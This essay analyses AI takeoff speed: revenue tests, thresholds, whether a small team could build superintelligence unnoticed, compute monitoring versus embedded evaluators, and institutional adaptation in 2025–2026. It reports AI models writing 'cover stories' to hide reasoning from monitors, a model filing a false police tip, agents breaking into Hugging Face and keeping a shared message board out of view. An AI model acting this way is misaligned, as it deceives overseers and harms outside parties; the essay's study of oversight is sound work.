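Christiano took the slow view to mean that AI would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. The fast view allows a takeoff to begin at almost any point before that. He put AI revenue just before a fast takeoff at between $10 million a year, which would be something like "ten people in a basement", and $10 trillion a year. That range spans six tenfold increases. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin during any of the six, each one that passes without a takeoff rules out a sixth of the possibilities the fast view originally allowed.

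The slow view expected to get through all six steps, so it gains each time. If annual revenue has reached $R$ dollars without a takeoff, the odds shift toward the slow view by a factor of

$$\frac{6}{13-\log_{10}R}$$

| Annual AI revenue, with no takeoff yet | Share of the fast view's range ruled out | Shift toward the slow view |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
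| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 |

Christiano guessed that revenue from large general AI systems would be around $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion in another two or three years, if not sooner. Revenue grew faster than that. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion, and Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February. Those two companies alone add up to $34 billion, which gives a factor of about 2.4 against the fast view, so someone who began with even odds would now give that view about 29%. The total is probably well above $34 billion by now, but even $100 billion would only raise the factor to 3.

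Byrnes rejected the test. He said his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much language models will earn, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He also thought anyone could have foreseen a market of more than $1 billion, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and machines had been doing some of its low-end work since the 1990s.

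Christiano answered that a takeoff is fast only if earlier AI hasn't already transformed the world, so Byrnes must expect language models to stop short of that. He argued that if Byrnes expected them to stop before $10 trillion, Byrnes should say where, because otherwise he could explain away each new milestone after it happened.

Christiano has the stronger case in this exchange on language models, but the test is much weaker evidence about a basement team because it measures the revenue of the whole industry. A team with a different kind of AI could earn nothing until the week of its takeoff, no matter how much OpenAI was earning. The industry's growth is evidence against Byrnes mainly because it makes language models look more likely to reach superintelligence themselves.

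The test also doesn't rule out a fast takeoff inside a large company. Revenue would have to grow almost 300-fold to get from $34 billion to $10 trillion, which would take two and a half years even if it grew tenfold every year. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters now expect, revenue won't have had time to grow that much. Christiano raised this possibility in 2023, when he said the most realistic case for a fast takeoff was that AI might arrive too soon for its weaker versions to have a large effect first.

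### A threshold nobody has reached

A steady trend can also produce a sudden change when it reaches a threshold, as one of AI Impacts' ten clear cases shows. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner a few years later. Planes got faster almost every year after that, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. Planes didn't suddenly improve in 1919, but that year one made the flight, about four times as fast as the best liner. By AI Impacts' measure, it advanced the record by 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

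AI research may have a threshold of this kind. Computers already work faster than people, and companies can run huge numbers of copies of a model, but these advantages matter little while people still have to choose what to work on and judge the results. In METR's November tests, public models were still weak at this kind of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI's judgment became good enough to run research without people, its advantages in speed and numbers could take effect all at once.

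Shah and colleagues consider thresholds the best argument for expecting a jump, but they doubt that a threshold would matter much, because other technologies have thresholds too and large jumps are still rare. That reasoning is a reasonable starting point for most technologies, but it's less convincing for AI research because, unlike a plane, AI could help design its successors. Shah and colleagues also think there is a significant chance that capability will leap within a short time once AI can do expert-level research.

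Grace points out that people could probably have predicted one of the other jumps. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a rocket has to reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. Anyone tracking both trends could have seen that the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic would jump once rockets had the range. The equivalent for AI would be to track judgment separately from coding, as METR has begun to do. This is harder than tracking rockets because nobody knows how much judgment is enough.

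The record supports Christiano's view on jumps more than his view on speed. On the broadest measures, AI has improved quickly, and faster since around 2024, but no single model has landed far above the trend. Progress in planes was also smooth until the jump in 1919, though. These results also cover only systems that someone chose to test. METR measures mostly public models and warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable ones. A jump by a private system wouldn't appear on any of these charts until its builders let someone measure it.

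## Could a small team get there unnoticed?

A company can keep a system off the public charts by not releasing it. A team in a basement would also have to build the system with very little money, and this year's evidence suggests that would be much harder than keeping it secret.

### From $13,000 to $3.5 billion

Leading developers rarely publish what their training runs cost, so outsiders have to extrapolate. If the largest runs have kept growing 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4, they now take about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations. At the 2025 price per operation, Byrnes's training run would cost $13,000 and a run this large would cost around $3.5 billion.

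Running the models takes a lot of hardware too. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the largest flagship models of late 2025, needed at least several hundred megawatts of chips to serve their users. A basement team has no users, but it would still need enough memory to run one copy. Nesov thinks these models probably have several trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that running them efficiently takes several terabytes of fast memory, far more than the 32 gigabytes on a top gaming card.

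The cost of training an AI to any fixed level of ability falls quickly. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give for better algorithms and cheaper chips, a $3.5 billion training run would cost $13,000 in a little over eight years. Costs have fallen more slowly for nanochat, an open-source project that trains a language model about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for roughly one six-hundredth of the original cost. That cost fell 2.5-fold per year over seven years, and Byrnes attributes about a sixfold reduction of the total to hardware. At nanochat's pace, the $3.5 billion run would take nearly 14 years to fall to $13,000, within a basement team's budget.

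By then the leading companies would have moved on. While their spending grows 2.5-fold a year, a team with a fixed budget falls behind by another factor of 2.5 each year, even if it copies every published algorithm. Spending can't grow that fast for long, since a single training run would cost about $5 trillion after eight more years, but the gap wouldn't close when spending leveled off. So a small team that uses the same methods as everyone else can reproduce old abilities cheaply but has almost no chance of being first. To be first, it would need a different method, as Byrnes assumes.

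Renting chips may also become more expensive. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports Dwarkesh Patel's argument that the same chip brings in more money when it runs a smarter model, so the price of using one will rise. If a single H100, a common Nvidia data-center chip, could do a software engineer's job, companies would pay something like an engineer's salary to rent it. This would be a serious problem for a team that needs a thousand chips. If prices rose tenfold, Byrnes's team would pay $130,000 for its run, which it could probably still afford.

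### A startup with someone else's model

On November 6, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in quantum computing since the late 2000s. At first sight, this looks like a small team outdoing everyone else.

A quantum computer might answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits after far fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. After $T$ looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree $d$ at most $2T$ and values between 0 and 1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if this polynomial has variance $v$, at least one bit has an influence (the average change in the polynomial when that bit is flipped) no smaller than a fixed power of $v/d$. If they are right, an ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential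 one, and continue until the unread bits hardly affect the probability. The number of bits it reads grows like a power of $T$, so the quantum computer's advantage on most random strings can't be exponential.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's research system had a complete proof on the third day of a run and later improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised that the problem wasn't among the hundreds OpenAI solved in October, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If so, PSI solved a problem that a far richer company had failed to solve.

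But PSI's system was running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the startup's own software contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same model three days on the problem without that software. Either way, the most expensive part of the system came from one of the world's largest AI companies, which decided who could use the model and could presumably have withdrawn access. A startup that relies on Anthropic's best model may get ahead of Anthropic on one problem, but it would struggle to build a superintelligence without Anthropic finding out.

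PSI did keep the proof secret. It told Aaronson several weeks before the announcement, and he kept quiet. Some versions of a fast takeoff would last no longer than that.

### What fits on one graphics card

A team can avoid needing a company's permission by downloading an open model. This year's ARC Prize contest, where entrants run their programs offline on limited hardware, gives some idea of what the team could do with one. Entrants compete on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

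*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on the puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. On the games, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail another entry, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the games using a single workstation card for nine hours. That is close to what the best company models score on the standard setup, although some of the games were different and Frieder's entry used a lot of software written for the contest.

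The entry started from an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, which would take 352 gigabytes to store at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder removed some parts of the model and stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each. At three bits, even the full set would take only about 66 gigabytes. As the agent works out a game's rules, it writes them to files that it can read later. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which is closer to Hanson's picture of progress than to Yudkowsky's.

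As with PSI, a large company had already paid for the original training. The difference is that nobody can take an open model back or see what its users do with it.

People have also built cheap systems from scratch, with much lower scores. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small model trained on one gaming card in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short sets of rules that explain a puzzle, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. If a method like this were an early version of something much better, few people would notice, because language models already score far higher on the same test.

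### A hit game or a self-driving car

Small software companies sometimes beat large ones. In an online discussion of Christiano's views, one commenter guessed that the first AI to transform the world would look more like a small studio's hit game than a big-budget one. A small team can find one new trick that makes a program far more useful. Another participant added that software ideas become working programs quickly because processors and operating systems handle so many details. A team that only wants a powerful AI can also skip making it pleasant for customers to use.

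The commenter who made the comparison also acknowledged that it has limits. Companies trying to build self-driving cars compete largely over who can raise billions of dollars for engineers and hardware, and much of the economy works the same way.

Christiano answered in the discussion that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. People in a small field may ignore it until it pulls ahead, but in a big field they tend to notice and invest before then, as happened with solar power and digital computers. The main exceptions he could think of were private projects that put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, and he thought those were becoming rarer. Twenty person-years is within Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 for the last stretch to superintelligence, so one such project would be enough for Byrnes's scenario.

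Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point to Byrnes in 2025, arguing that someone with an enormous cluster would get a new method working before anyone could run it on a gaming card. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern. Systems built on the largest companies' models were doing very well on the public games by July, and a single card could do fairly well by December, only five months later. If a dangerous ability followed the same path, large companies would have it first, but small teams might get it before governments had decided what to do about those companies.

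Greenblatt also thought developers would combine an early version of a new method with language models, so the method would show up as a series of better products. Byrnes doubts the two would mix well. He compares this to installing something in a bright person's brain that makes her automatically repeat what others say, which he thinks would get in the way of her understanding anything. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from imitation, and that an AI could learn more from it because it sees far more examples.

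Another commenter questioned whether partial copies of the brain would have to be useful, and compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but if you copied a finished engine one part at a time, it might not run until you added the last part. Researchers copying the brain might also have nothing that works until the end, even though every stage of the brain's evolution had to work. This is a fair answer to the claim that a half-finished brain-like AI must be useful, but it doesn't establish whether a few people can work out what all the parts are.

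### Greenblatt's 3%

In his reply, Greenblatt put the probability of something very like the basement scenario at about 3%. In this scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger, better-resourced group has created powerful AI. He said he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who think it more likely.

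Thirty-two H100s at full speed could do about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations in two weeks, twice what Byrnes's training run would need, so the estimate allows the team enough computing power for his scenario. But it excludes some similar scenarios, such as a secretive group with 500 chips or a team of nine whose system took two months. The estimate also assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back for a long time, for example because of government rules. If they were, the estimate should presumably be higher.

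Greenblatt thinks a large jump in AI progress is more likely than success by a small team. He gave a 10% chance that a new method or a burst of algorithmic progress would bring at least two years' worth of AI progress at once, before AI can fully automate AI research. Two years of progress is perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. Presumably most of that 10% is for jumps made by well-funded groups, since he gives small groups so little chance.

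He also took the enormous investment in AI as evidence against the basement scenario. People who expected gradual progress had reason to expect such investment, while people who believed in the basement scenario had no particular reason to. He thought this should shift the odds against the scenario by about a factor of two. Someone who gave it a 50% chance would drop to 33%, but someone at 90% would drop only to 82%. Multiplying this by the shift from Christiano's revenue test would be a mistake, because investment and revenue are part of the same boom.

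Greenblatt said his 3% wasn't very stable. His estimate requires the team to finish before anyone larger does, and that deadline may matter more than the number. On the Dwarkesh Podcast this year, the interviewer put Greenblatt's date for automated AI research at around 2030, and Lifland and colleagues expect it sooner. In 2025, Byrnes expected the new kind of AI in 5 to 25 years, so nearly all of his range falls after those dates. If both forecasts are right, a large company's automated researchers will probably be looking for the missing algorithm before the basement team finds it.

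### How an ability can go unrecognized

Even experts can fail to recognize an ability that an AI has or is close to having. One reason is that a method may look unimpressive until it is almost finished, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI. This is the best case for a small team, because it could publish its early results and still go unnoticed.

A commenter asked Byrnes whether such an AI would have to reveal itself once it started learning about the outside world, since a basement can't supply much data or many experiments. Byrnes thinks it could learn a lot by reading. In one of his examples, it reads about cryptocurrency and plays with the code, and in 24 hours it goes from knowing nothing about the subject to understanding it better than any expert. Later it might run hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once. Somebody would certainly notice the experiments, but the system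 would already be superintelligent by then.

Tests can also miss an ability a system already has. This happened repeatedly this year with ARC-AGI-3, which compares the number of moves an AI needs on each level with the number a person needs on a first attempt. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the person. The score depends heavily on the "harness", the software that shows the model each position and controls what the model can remember.

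| Model | Standard harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains part of the gap. OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved an old open problem in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material to make room for new. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

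The 95.4% came from a small group of outside researchers. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. They didn't change the model. But they reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result, which helped somewhat, and they used public games that anyone could study in advance.

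OpenAI's own harness raised the scores of the two Astra models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the 62.7% and says that the standard harness does let a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness. Crediting the harness separately is reasonable when comparing models, but the higher score is more useful for predicting what people could suddenly do with AI, because anyone with access to a model can add a harness.

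A small team can find an ability like this, as Zeng and colleagues did, though usually in a model that somebody else paid for. Finding it doesn't require a new training run. Amodei's proposed waiting period starts when a company builds a much stronger model, so a better harness for an old model might not trigger it.

A company may also know exactly how strong its model is and not tell anyone. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The models don't yet surpass people in virtually every field. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that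 "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Outsiders often learn about such models by accident or all at once. *ai 162 visions of mythos* says a leak revealed that Anthropic had a larger model called Mythos, which the company believed was a big advance in cybersecurity. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a single day in October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and the file's name carries a date 13 days earlier. Secrecy can make steady progress look sudden to outsiders. The release felt like a jump to mathematicians, but people inside OpenAI had presumably watched the results build up.

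This form of secrecy requires a company rich enough to train the strongest models, not a small team, and thousands of the company's employees may know that something is going on. An unnoticed takeoff now looks far more likely than one achieved by a small team.

### What chip trackers and evaluators can see

The two main proposals for noticing a takeoff in time, monitoring computing power and putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, would catch different things.

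| What people overlook | Monitoring of computing power | Evaluators inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| A method that still looks weak | Misses it if it needs few chips | Could see it only if that company is working on it |
| An ability that tests fail to draw out | Misses it | Might find it by trying other setups |
| A strong model that its company keeps private | Could show a large training run, but not what the model can do | Could test the model directly |

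Clark summarizes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of measures needed to monitor computing power well enough to stop AI progress. Governments would track chips from the manufacturer onward, build location trackers into them, move most computing into a small number of registered data centers, and inspect any other site with significant computing power. This would work well against large projects, which are hard to hide even without monitoring because they need people to lay cables, replace faulty parts and test the power supply, and some of the equipment takes months to arrive.

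Inspections based on a computing threshold would work less well every year. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a system that needs $10^{25}$ operations today will need only $10^{24}$ in about two years. Inspectors would have to lower their threshold tenfold every two years to keep catching systems with the same ability, and each time they would have many more sites to visit.

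Outside evaluators depend on what a company gives them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of GPT-5.5. It adds that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute anyway.

An evaluator inside a company can detect much more than a chip tracker can. In eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, METR found that AI was speeding up the company's research, which no chip tracker could have shown. But an evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about a team elsewhere. Even full access to a model may not be enough if the model misleads its testers. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

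The evaluators also have to be able to share what they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, so a government that relied on the published version would know less about the speed of AI research than the evaluators do.

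## How well have people and institutions kept up so far?

Since 2024, the length of the tasks AI can finish has grown about tenfold a year on METR's measure. That makes 2025 and 2026 a partial test of how well society adapts to fast progress, though nothing like a jump to superintelligence within weeks has happened. If people and institutions have struggled at this pace, they would almost certainly do worse in a fast takeoff. Coping so far would be much weaker evidence that they could handle one, because they would have less time and mistakes could be permanent.

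### Many users, small gains

More than a billion people now use AI, and it has spread faster than some earlier technologies. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, an analysis by Bick, Blandin and Deming for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. Three years after IBM launched its first personal computer, only about 20% used a PC. The comparison slightly favors AI, because chatbots are free to try and run on phones people already own.

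Firms have moved more slowly. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20% of European firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

Productivity gains were smaller still. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI was saving American workers 1.6% of their total work hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied. Both estimates mostly describe how slowly chatbots, an earlier generation of AI, changed work. They don't measure how much today's agents,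 which can finish days of work, could change it.

Researchers adopted AI faster than most people did. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, though only 27% thought they had adequate training. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that by early 2026 over 80% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

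### More ideas than scientists can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the best recent evidence on what happens after people adopt AI. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

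However, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

One would expect this if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas worth testing each month and could run ten experiments. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still runs ten experiments a month, and after a year it has 120 untested ideas. It benefits from being able to pick the best ten ideas out of twenty, but it doesn't make discoveries twice as fast.

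Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the results. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that a mathematician can review a proof at a desk, while a biologist may have to run a laboratory experiment to check the AI's answer.

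These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Google also sells AI, but that gave it no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog. An OpenAI study gives a similar picture of where AI helps. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists exchanged with ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

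Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and expensive and often give only part of the answer. Biomedicine may therefore get more time to adapt than mathematics.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Progress in mathematics did not have to wait for laboratory work. In February, Computational Complexity quoted Martin Hairer, who won mathematics' highest prize, the Fields Medal, as saying that the subject was "quite 'safe'". On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Experts still underestimated the pace. In October, another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, publicly guessed that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). Alpöge and Claude had a proof in November.

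Mathematicians started using AI within months. Abrishami found that the share of new math papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 new papers in two fields from one week in September. About 40% disclosed some use of AI, and 35% disclosed using it for the mathematics itself. When De Bie wrote to every paper's authors to ask for clear statements, some of the replies were AI-generated. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. These counts cover different sets of papers, and some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more open about what they were already doing.

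Quick adoption didn't mean that people were adapting well. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives more of the results:

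| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% | 9% |
| Ease of getting a tenured job | 76% | 7% |
| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |

Among those who used AI for research, more than half disliked it, but over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month, which DeepTech suggests was mostly out of fear of falling behind. They had adopted the technology but felt they got little benefit from it.

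The survey measured mood and intentions, not how many people left. It began as a small questionnaire within one department, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

Some respondents had also stopped sharing ideas. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and the visitor agreed to tackle it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they now avoided talking about unfinished work or ending a paper with suggestions for future research. Fast AI gave these people a reason to share less, as Yudkowsky expects when competitors race, whereas Hanson expects good ideas to leak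 and rivals to catch up.

Departments have adapted to AI much more slowly than their students. Over half of the respondents gave their department a failing grade for its response to AI. DeepTech reports that most departments had no clear rules on how much AI a paper may use or how a hiring committee should judge work done with AI. One respondent described the financial worry by comparing a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year with $2,000 worth of AI for a professor.

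### Who gets the credit

On September 11, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They had discussed it for only a week and decided the matter was too urgent for wider consultation, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026). More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

The medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems. They object that AI companies treat solving them as the goal, while mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. After a proof appears, other mathematicians lecture on it, simplify it and eventually teach it to students, which can take decades. Companies were announcing results so fast that nobody had time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas or cite earlier work. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel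 Prize' decry the AI invasion*, quotes the medallists' description of mathematicians as "a miniature version of humanity". They expect other professions to face the same problem.

Some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no single person can fully absorb it. András Juhász of Oxford argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the aim should be to increase what the public knows and understands, whoever makes the discoveries. He thinks many critics confuse this aim with fear for their jobs, a fear he admits to sharing. Both may be right about the future of mathematics,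 but neither explains how a graduate student can get hired next year.

Hiring in mathematics depends on who gets credit for results, and there is no agreement on how to assign credit for proofs by AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that every result should have specific authors who take credit for it and responsibility for its correctness. Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the two companies proved the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory within hours of each other late that month. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told a newspaper that until the end of August, hiring and promotion still depended mainly on who proved a theorem first.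 That is a poor way to choose between job candidates if AI can prove the theorem in an afternoon.

Some rules are changing. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed statements about AI use, and De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of this year. In October the Simons Foundation, a private funder, announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to pay for checking AI-assisted results. One mathematician objected that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdoc positions and do nothing about permanent jobs. A publisher can start requiring statements in a few months, but thousands of departments also have to change what they reward, and most have barely started.

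### One withdrawn standard and millions of websites

Two security cases from this year show how much the speed of a response depends on who has to act. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on July 29, according to a September article on PostQuantum.com.

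This adaptation was about as easy as one could be, because nobody had deployed HAWK and its designers could end the problem with one decision. Replacing a standard that people already use takes far longer. In 2022 the US government set a target of 2035 for moving its own systems to quantum-resistant encryption, although experts had seen the danger coming since the 1990s.

The PHP case was harder because PHP, a programming language, was already in use on an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Each website remained vulnerable until someone installed the fixes there. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would get to the websites first. The BBC, the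 Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

By October 26, attackers had succeeded only against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, and nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK. That was a good result, and AI deserves some of the credit, since defenders used it to find the flaws. But well-run organizations with staff on call can protect themselves in hours, while a small business may not know what programming language its website uses. Much of the web may still have been vulnerable after those five days without reported mass attacks.

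If AI finds serious flaws more often, the number of fixes will matter as well as the speed of each one. A team that needs two days to test and install an emergency fix can manage one a month without much trouble. If it needed to install one a day, it would fall further and further behind unless it automated the work or left some flaws open.

### How long it took to notice

HAWK and PHP were easy to respond to in one respect, because somebody told the people responsible what was wrong. In this year's incidents with AI agents, companies first had to notice that something had happened.

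In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9, along with other unintended actions on real websites. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the police system had marked it as spam, but two months is more than a fifth of the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027*. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the previous autumn, so a company that monitored only its newest and strongest systems could have missed the tip.

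Once Anthropic knew, it acted much faster. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which a company can do with a single instruction. OpenAI had also been slow to notice a problem, discovering its models' shared message board only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and METR published an independent investigation in August. California sued on November 16, almost four months after the disclosure.

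These delays probably understate the problem, because they come only from incidents that companies eventually found and chose to report. Better monitoring could shorten the delays a great deal, since most of the time went into finding out what the AI had done rather than deciding how to stop it.

### Five years to enforce a law

The European Union's AI Act is the best evidence of how long a major AI law takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained its main powers over developers of general-purpose AI in August 2026.

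| Date | What happened to the law | What AI was like |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed it | GPT-3 was less than a year old, and ChatGPT didn't exist |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agreed on the main terms | GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person a few minutes |
| August 2024 | It entered into force | OpenAI was a month away from releasing its first "reasoning" model |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models began | GPT-5 could finish tasks that take a person a few hours |
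| August 2026 | The Commission gained powers to enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies |

At the 2019–2025 rate, METR's task length doubles almost ten times in five years and three months, about a 900-fold increase, and progress since 2024 has been faster. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which now matter most. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, so a slow process can partly keep up if the people running it are willing to change the text along the way.

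The timing was lucky. The Commission gained its powers on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it had proposed the law only when ChatGPT came out, and the process had taken just as long, it would not have gained these powers until March 2028.

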